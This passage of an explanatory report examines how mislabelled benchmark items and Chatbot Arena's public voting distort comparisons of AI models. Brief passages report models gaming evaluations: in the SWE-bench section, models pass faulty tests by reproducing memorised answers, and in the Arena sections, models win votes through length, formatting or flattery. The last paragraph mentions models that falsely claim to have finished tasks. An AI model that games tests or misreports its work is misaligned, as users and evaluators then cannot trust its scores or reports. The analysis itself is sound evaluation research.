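Northcutt and colleagues therefore had people check the flagged items. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each one and decided whether it matched the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, Quick, Draw! and Amazon Reviews, they checked a random sample of the flagged items and scaled up the result.

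| Dataset | Where the labels came from | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits that people copied from a form | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labellers who filtered image search results | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | The newsgroup where someone posted a message | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | The majority of three labellers | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Labellers who filtered image search results | 1.54% |
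| IMDB | The score that a film reviewer gave | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | The stars that a customer gave | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Crowd workers who filtered image search results | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labellers who filtered image search results | 5.85% |
| Quick, Draw! | The word that a player had to draw | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3 per cent. Four of the datasets use unwitting labels, taken from newsgroup posts, reviews and a drawing game. Their error rates range from 1 to 10 per cent, so unwitting labels were not always worse than deliberate ones.

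Quick, Draw! has the highest error rate because the game gives players a word and labels whatever they draw with it, even if the drawing is unfinished or shows something else. Confident learning flagged 6.8 million of the 50.4 million drawings. Workers checked 2,500 of these and rejected the labels of 1,870, which suggests that about 5.1 million labels are wrong.

On average, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged items as errors, ranging from 15 per cent for MNIST to 90 per cent for AudioSet. Counting flagged items can therefore greatly overstate the number of errors, and may have done so in Pan and colleagues' estimates for preference data.

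The audit also missed errors, because the workers saw only flagged items. In a second check, more careful reviewers looked at flagged and unflagged ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each instead of five. They found a problem with 16 per cent of the unflagged ones, which would raise ImageNet's estimated error rate from 6 to about 20 per cent. But in more than half of those cases, the recorded label and a second label were both right.

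#### Changes in ranking

Removing the errors made almost no difference to the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole. The ranking changed much more when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the mislabelled pictures for which workers had agreed on a better label. On those pictures, correcting the labels moved a large model called NASNet from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last place to first.

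The researchers then imitated a noisier benchmark by removing correctly labelled pictures at random. When the share of mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9 to 9 per cent, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, the small VGG-11 overtook VGG-19 after an increase of about five percentage points. The researchers suggest that large models are better at learning patterns, including those in labelling errors.

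The audit's method may have exaggerated these reversals. The researchers used ResNet-50 to find the errors in ImageNet, and workers chose between the original label and the one ResNet-50 predicted. Every corrected label was therefore a ResNet-50 prediction, which favors models that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

### How ImageNet's labelling question caused errors

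ImageNet sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and many of its errors come from the question that its labellers answered. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, describe how its creators chose the labels:

1. They searched the web for the name of a category, such as "whippet dog". Every picture that came up received the proposed label "whippet".
2. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk a description of whippets and a grid of these pictures. The workers selected every picture that contained a whippet, and ignored anything else in it.
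3. If a large enough majority selected a picture, it went into the dataset as a whippet.

The workers never chose between categories and didn't know what the others were. A worker asked whether a picture contains a whippet may well say yes if it shows a similar dog. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier alone, which few people can tell apart. Since the question leads everyone towards the same answer, the majority vote in step 3 will not remove the error.

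Tsipras and colleagues asked new workers the same question about 10,000 of the pictures, using other plausible labels as well as the stored one. For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the stored one. Workers accepted far fewer labels when the researchers showed them side by side and asked for the best, so much of the confusion came from how the original question was asked.

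The question also allowed pictures with several objects. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two categories, and for nearly a third of these, most workers thought the stored label didn't describe the main object. For example, a picture of a soldier might be labeled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) even though "military uniform" is also a category.

#### Models that learn the habits of a dataset

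Models can often guess which of several correct labels ImageNet has stored. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the stored one about 30 per cent of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71 per cent of the time. ImageNet's training pictures came from the same kind of search as its test pictures, so the models could learn which pictures tend to come up under "desktop computer", which raises their scores but is useless outside ImageNet.

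Beyer and colleagues collected new labels by asking five people to judge up to eight possible labels at once for each image, then combining their answers with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet's original labels went with about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models they tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Much of the stronger models' apparent progress had come from predicting the original labels more closely, without a matching improvement in recognising objects.

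#### The 2026 relabelling

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as a test set. Seven trained labellers worked on groups of related categories, discussed difficult cases with the researchers, and could give a picture several labels. The researchers found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of pictures that showed nothing from any category. A third of the pictures needed more than one label.

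The table shows the accuracy of five models with the old and new labels. With the new labels, a model is counted as right if it gives any of a picture's correct labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |

Here the corrections changed the ranking on the whole test set. SigLIP2, which learned from pictures and their captions, overtook DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2. General-purpose models like GPT-5.4 gained most, and models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained least, perhaps because they had learned some of its errors. SigLIP2 may have gained partly because the labellers saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same type. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may have influenced the labellers.

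### Language benchmarks

#### GoEmotions

Audits of language benchmarks have found errors with very different causes. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) presented 58,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions or "neutral". The labellers were native English speakers from India who were not shown who wrote each comment or which forum it came from.

The labelling company Surge AI had its own workers review a random sample of 1,000 of these comments, and they judged 308 to be badly mislabelled. The original labellers had marked "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. Surge AI blames labellers who didn't know American slang and jokes, but also shows that missing context mattered. For example, one comment about "traps" makes sense only to a reader who knows that it comes from a bodybuilding forum, where the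 word refers to shoulder muscles.

Surge AI sells labelling, so it had an interest in finding errors. It did not report how correcting the labels would change any model's score. The only evidence on that comes from a much smaller experiment in *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), where researchers used a language model to revise the labels of 31 training comments from GoEmotions. A classifier trained with the revised labels did slightly better, but similar revisions to two other emotion datasets gave worse or mixed results.

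#### MMLU and GSM8K

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to virology, which students collected from practice exams and other online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), researchers checked a sample of the questions by hand and traced them to their original source where they could. They estimated that 6.5 per cent contained an error, close to the rate in the opening example. In virology the figure was 57 per cent. They also tried to correct the errors automatically, but this was difficult even with a list of error types to look for.

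GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that hired writers composed for OpenAI. In 2021, OpenAI had other people solve a sample of the problems again, and their answers differed from the stored ones 1.7 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned GSM8K and 14 other benchmarks by inspecting the questions that models had been marked wrong on, then correcting or removing those that were faulty. Leading models still failed some of the simple problems that remained.

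Those failures had been easy to overlook. If 2 per cent of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong and a model scores 97 per cent, its developer may blame the benchmark for nearly all of the missing 3 points. But the model would still be getting one primary school arithmetic question in 100 wrong, which matters to someone who relies on it for thousands of calculations.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions submitted by specialists. Its organisers wanted questions that models could not answer, so they discarded any exact-answer question that a model got right. They told reviewers to expect to spend three to five minutes on each question. Reviewers did not have to solve a question if they lacked the knowledge or would have needed more than five minutes.

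Keeping only the questions that models get wrong also selects for questions with wrong recorded answers. If specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and models can solve 90 per cent of the sound ones, 95 of the 950 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions are kept too, because a model that answers correctly will not match the recorded answer. Faulty questions then make up about a third of the benchmark, although they were only 5 per cent of the submissions.

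In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked 321 chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, using a group of experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted around 30 per cent of the benchmark's answers and supported around 50 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

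The benchmark's organisers then did their own check and found that experts disagreed with 18 per cent of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25 per cent if one dissenting expert was enough. Part of the difference between the two audits therefore comes from how much disagreement each required.

In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* tested eight leading models on a checked and revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Their accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors. The models had lost points on many questions that they could answer correctly.

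### Tests that programmers wrote for themselves

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of programming tasks, takes its labels from people who didn't know they were grading AI. When programmers fix a bug in a shared project, they usually add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. SWE-bench gives a model the old code and the description of the bug, then runs the programmer's tests, which the model hasn't seen, on its solution.

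The programmers wrote these tests to check their own solutions, so the tests may depend on details that nobody else could guess. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution that uses another name will fail. In another, the programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three even though the task describes only one.

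OpenAI hired software engineers in 2024 to remove such tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 of these 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had serious faults. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and there may be more faulty tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not recheck.

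Some models passed these faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got its own, Anthropic's and Google's models to reproduce programmers' solutions or details of the tasks from memory. Like Model B, these models could gain points by repeating a memorized answer that they had no good reason to give.

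OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which also takes its tests from existing projects. It later audited 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken, while groups of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

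### Which benchmarks still separate leading models

A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models when their scores approach the share of its items that are sound. The table shows the score of a model that solves every sound item and fails every flawed one.

| Benchmark | Estimated share flawed | Score on sound items alone | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | 93.5% | Over 90% |
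| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16.4% | At most 83.6% | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% | About 70% | 80.3% |

MMLU and SWE-bench Verified leave little room to measure further improvement in models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This can happen because some tests accept incomplete solutions, and because a model can sometimes guess or remember what a strict test requires. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or from passing more broken tasks.

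GSM8K no longer separates leading models either, because they have scored above 95 per cent for years. It is less clear whether Humanity's Last Exam does. The eight models in *HLE-Verified* all gained from the corrections, but their gains differed by up to about three points, so a lead smaller than that on the original version may not be real. ImageNet still shows differences between image classifiers, but they are a fair guide to which model recognises objects better only when the new labels are used.

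Newer benchmarks have similar problems. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent examine 168 benchmarks and found serious faults in more than a quarter of the tasks. The faults included wrong answers, ambiguous instructions and broken software. Errors also spread, because developers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong labels that later benchmarks had copied unchanged. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. It may have been trained on the benchmark's answers or on data with the same errors.

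Correcting wrong answers does not always change how models rank. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed 125 suspect medical questions, and the accuracy of all twelve models rose by two to three points. Their order stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied ended up 0.3 points apart. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database queries in which corrections did change the ranking of methods. Wrong answers in a benchmark distort comparisons when only some models have learned to repeat them, but have little effect when no model gives them. The error rate alone doesn't show how many errors only some models repeat.

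### When models audit the answers

Most recent audits use AI models to find suspicious answers, and some also use them to decide which ones are wrong. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it can bias a benchmark towards the answers the models themselves would give.

Suppose the developers of the 1,000-question benchmark audit it with a model that gives the same answers as Model B. They recheck only the 48 questions where B disagrees with the stored answer, which is correct for 28 of them and wrong for 20. The auditing model gives B's answer on all 48, so the developers delete them. B now scores 100 per cent on the remaining 952 questions. Model A, which answers every question correctly, scores 95.8 per cent because the benchmark still contains the 40 wrong answers that B repeats. The audit has removed a third of the errors but increased B's undeserved lead from 1.2 to 4.2 points.

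Real audits have parts of this design. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without checking it whenever all their models agreed with it, which happened for half of ImageNet's validation set. For *Jais 3* (2026), three leading models reviewed only the Arabic benchmark questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. *Jais 3* acknowledges that this misses faults in questions where every model gives the benchmark's answer. Audits like these miss any labelling error that all the models have learned.

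The opposite mistake, deleting a sound question because models get it wrong, is harder to measure. In the medical audit, researchers tried to guard against it by hiding the other models' answers from the auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, instructing a second reviewer to defend the stored answer, and including 60 questions that every model had solved. On 94 questions, all twelve models had missed the stored answer and at least eight had chosen the same alternative. The audit rejected the stored answer to 59 of these, and in 45 cases the reviewer's own answer matched the models' alternative. The stored answers may well have been wrong, but no doctor checked them, and models that learned from similar text could also share a medical misconception.

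People and models make different mistakes, which is an argument for using both. In earlier work that Volkov and colleagues describe, labellers re-examined difficult pictures on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, and accepted the model's label about half the time. If GPT-4o had decided alone, it would have introduced about as many errors as it removed. OpenAI's engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, while its agents did so in 4.1 per cent. Lenient tests raise models' scores, so an audit that starts from models' failures can easily miss them.

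The risk of removing correct labels is greatest where the labels record how people react. If a model fails to notice that a comment is sarcastic, an auditor with the same weakness will call the human label an error. Deleting the comment from the benchmark would then raise the model's score, because the benchmark would no longer include a case where the model misunderstands people.

Evidence independent of both the labellers and the models can settle some disputes. One photograph in ImageNet had the label "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. The labellers working with Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder".

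## Public votes as a test of models

A benchmark with stored answers is only useful if those answers are right and models haven't memorised them. Chatbot Arena avoids both problems by having no stored answers. Visitors to its website ask whatever they like, read two models' answers and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and, in 2026, Arena.

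### From votes to ratings

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the site produces its ranking:

1. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models without showing their names.
2. The visitor compares the answers, and can continue the conversation if neither is clearly better.
3. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Only then does the site reveal the names.
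4. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes, which gives each model a rating.

The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), used the Elo system from chess (LMSYS is the research organisation that then ran the site). The later ratings keep the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means that a model's odds of winning are ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

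A model that leads another by 100 points should therefore win 64 per cent of their comparisons, and one that leads by 20 points should win about 53 per cent.

The formula can rank two models that visitors have never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A gets a higher rating than C. This works only if visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions, but their questions have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that the site retired early keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts, even if it would have done better or worse on the later prompts.

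### Who votes, and what they miss

The voters are unpaid, but they can use the models for free. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Their prompts covered around 600 topics, including poetry, programming and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1 per cent of prompts. The prompts still reflect the voters' interests. Singh and colleagues note that one set of 33,000 conversations includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mention Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded questions about a long contract or report.

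To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers without knowing which models wrote them. The students spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

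The agreement is good, but the test was fairly easy because it compared GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, with two much weaker ones. Even so, the voters underestimated its lead. They preferred it to Llama 2 in 81 per cent of comparisons, while the two students preferred it in 87 and 89 per cent. On the rating scale, these percentages correspond to leads of about 250 points for the voters and about 330 and 370 for the students.

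Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, about as many as if both sides had chosen at random. One winning answer contained a made-up quotation from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. As a labelling company, Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise unpaid voters, and its figure is hard to reconcile with the students' results. But voters are likely to miss errors of this kind. They can easily tell whether a poem is funny, but checking a quotation or a diagnosis takes time or expertise, and nobody requires them to do it.

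### Length, formatting and tone

Voters may also judge answers by their appearance. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a similar site that the French government runs, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully or may rely on their length, tone or formatting. Reward models trained on labels can learn to favor the same features.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for this. It adds four differences between the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula: length, headings, bold text and lists. The formula then estimates the effect of each difference along with the strength of each model:

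log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (weight × difference in style)

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three. If answers from two equally strong models differed only in length, and by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the longer answer would win about 56 per cent of the time, an advantage of about 43 rating points. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

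The adjustment removes the average advantage of longer answers, whatever its cause. It treats extra words in a recipe the same way whether they give the oven temperature or describe the cook's grandmother. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The four features also leave out tone, so a model that wins votes by being warm or flattering keeps that advantage.

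Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined about 137,000 votes from the French site. When they considered length, formatting and language together, a typical difference in bold text went with 11 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 8 per cent for length and 3 per cent for emojis. Extra length mattered much more for short answers than for long ones. This suggests that voters partly reward completeness, because a short answer is more likely to be missing something.

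If the adjustment removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should match tests of ability more closely than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking and 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference that could be chance. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. But individual models can change rank sharply. On the French site in July 2026, switching on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings, because only an experiment that changes an answer's presentation but not its content could separate bias from quality.

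### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Willison quotes Meta's announcement that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. People could only download a different version. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

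Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the version "experimental". But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

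The site has since tightened its rules. Under the policy that Arena (2026) updated in April, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the released version.

### Private testing and access to data

Later in April 2025, Singh and colleagues published a broader criticism. They found that LMArena let companies test several versions of a model anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google ten between January and March.

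Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the difference was meaningless because each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. But with that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

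The extra points disappear as new votes come in. Arena calculated that a company that ran 50 tests would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and less after that. It objected to a simulation in the study that showed much larger gains, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. But companies usually test versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may also have been luck, but a company that picks a version voters truly prefer keeps the advantage.

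The study also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2 per cent of it and OpenAI's 20.4 per cent, partly because the site showed their models more often. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large companies have more of these models. It also disputed the study's figure of 8.8 per cent for open models, which left out models whose developers publish the parameters but not everything else. Arena put the total for both kinds at 40.9 per cent, close to the 38.6 per cent reached by adding the study's own figures.

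Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena has its reputation to protect. Arena denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena now treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. But companies can still test several versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit companies to about three versions at a time.

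### When votes become the target

New votes correct for luck but not for errors that voters fail to notice. Suppose a laboratory tests two versions of a model on the same 100 prompts. Version B gets ten answers wrong that version A gets right, but B's answers are longer, so it wins 56 per cent of the time when voters see no other difference. If voters notice three of the ten errors, B loses those three comparisons and wins about 54 of the other 97. The laboratory chooses B, and more votes would only make it more confident in that choice. OpenAI's A/B tests before the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because they measured users' approval.

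Laboratories can also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of examples and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training examples from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

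The model became much better at the site's kind of prompt without improving on MMLU's exam questions. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the answers, so the experiment does not show how real voters would have reacted. The experiment is still good evidence that the site's data can help a model on the site's prompts. Old prompts are also useful preparation for new votes because visitors repeat them. In the data Cohere received, 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

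### How reliable the votes are

As with training labels, random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that many voters share. If one in five visitors voted at random, a 100-point lead would shrink only to about 79 points. Voters who always picked the longer answer, however, could change the models' ranking.

When models are closely ranked, a few votes can change their order even if nobody votes dishonestly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would rarely have this effect. A lead that depends on so few votes is best treated as a tie. Rankings based on MT-bench, for which experts judged answers to carefully prepared questions, were noticeably more stable.

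Huang and colleagues also cite studies showing that a fairly small number of dishonest votes could change the top of the ranking. As safeguards, Arena filters out conversations that reveal a model's identity and does not count votes on models that visitors have picked by name. Chiang and colleagues developed a test that flags people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. In a small trial, its stricter setting flagged 13 of 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and one of 25 ordinary users.

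Voters' standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In 14 pairs of models that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet the stronger model in each pair won the same share of the votes that chose a winner in 2024 as in 2023, which supports the site's use of comparisons. But voters applied a harsher standard when they labelled an answer "bad" in 2024 than in 2023, so developers who combine such labels from different years will mix two standards.

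The best argument for public votes is that they cover what people actually ask, including new requests and ones with no single right answer. Different groups of voters also reach similar results. Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the French site's ranking and Arena's across 49 models. Both groups may favor bold text, but the agreement suggests that the ranking does not depend on the particular preferences of one site's visitors.

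### Arena as a business

Chatbot Arena began as a university project and is now a company that sells evaluations. AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* reports that by June 2026 it had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes. Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In October it raised $200 million from investors led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Its paid service, which began in September 2025, uses visitors' feedback to give AI developers and other businesses a detailed analysis of how models perform, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

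Visitors' unpaid votes have therefore become a product, sold as evaluations, and some of the customers are companies whose models Arena ranks. Arena calls itself a neutral third party. It has a strong reason to be neutral, since a ranking nobody trusts would be worth little, but it also has a reason to keep large customers happy. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

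Other researchers have applied the method to more specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) describes sites where people compare code or answers to scientific questions, and introduces one for complete data analyses. The new site also records voters' reasons and whether the analysis ran properly, which gives some evidence beyond the vote.

Arena has added an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, and Claude Fable was ninth. These faults matter more than formatting but are harder for users to detect, as with the failed travel bookings that simulated users could not see.
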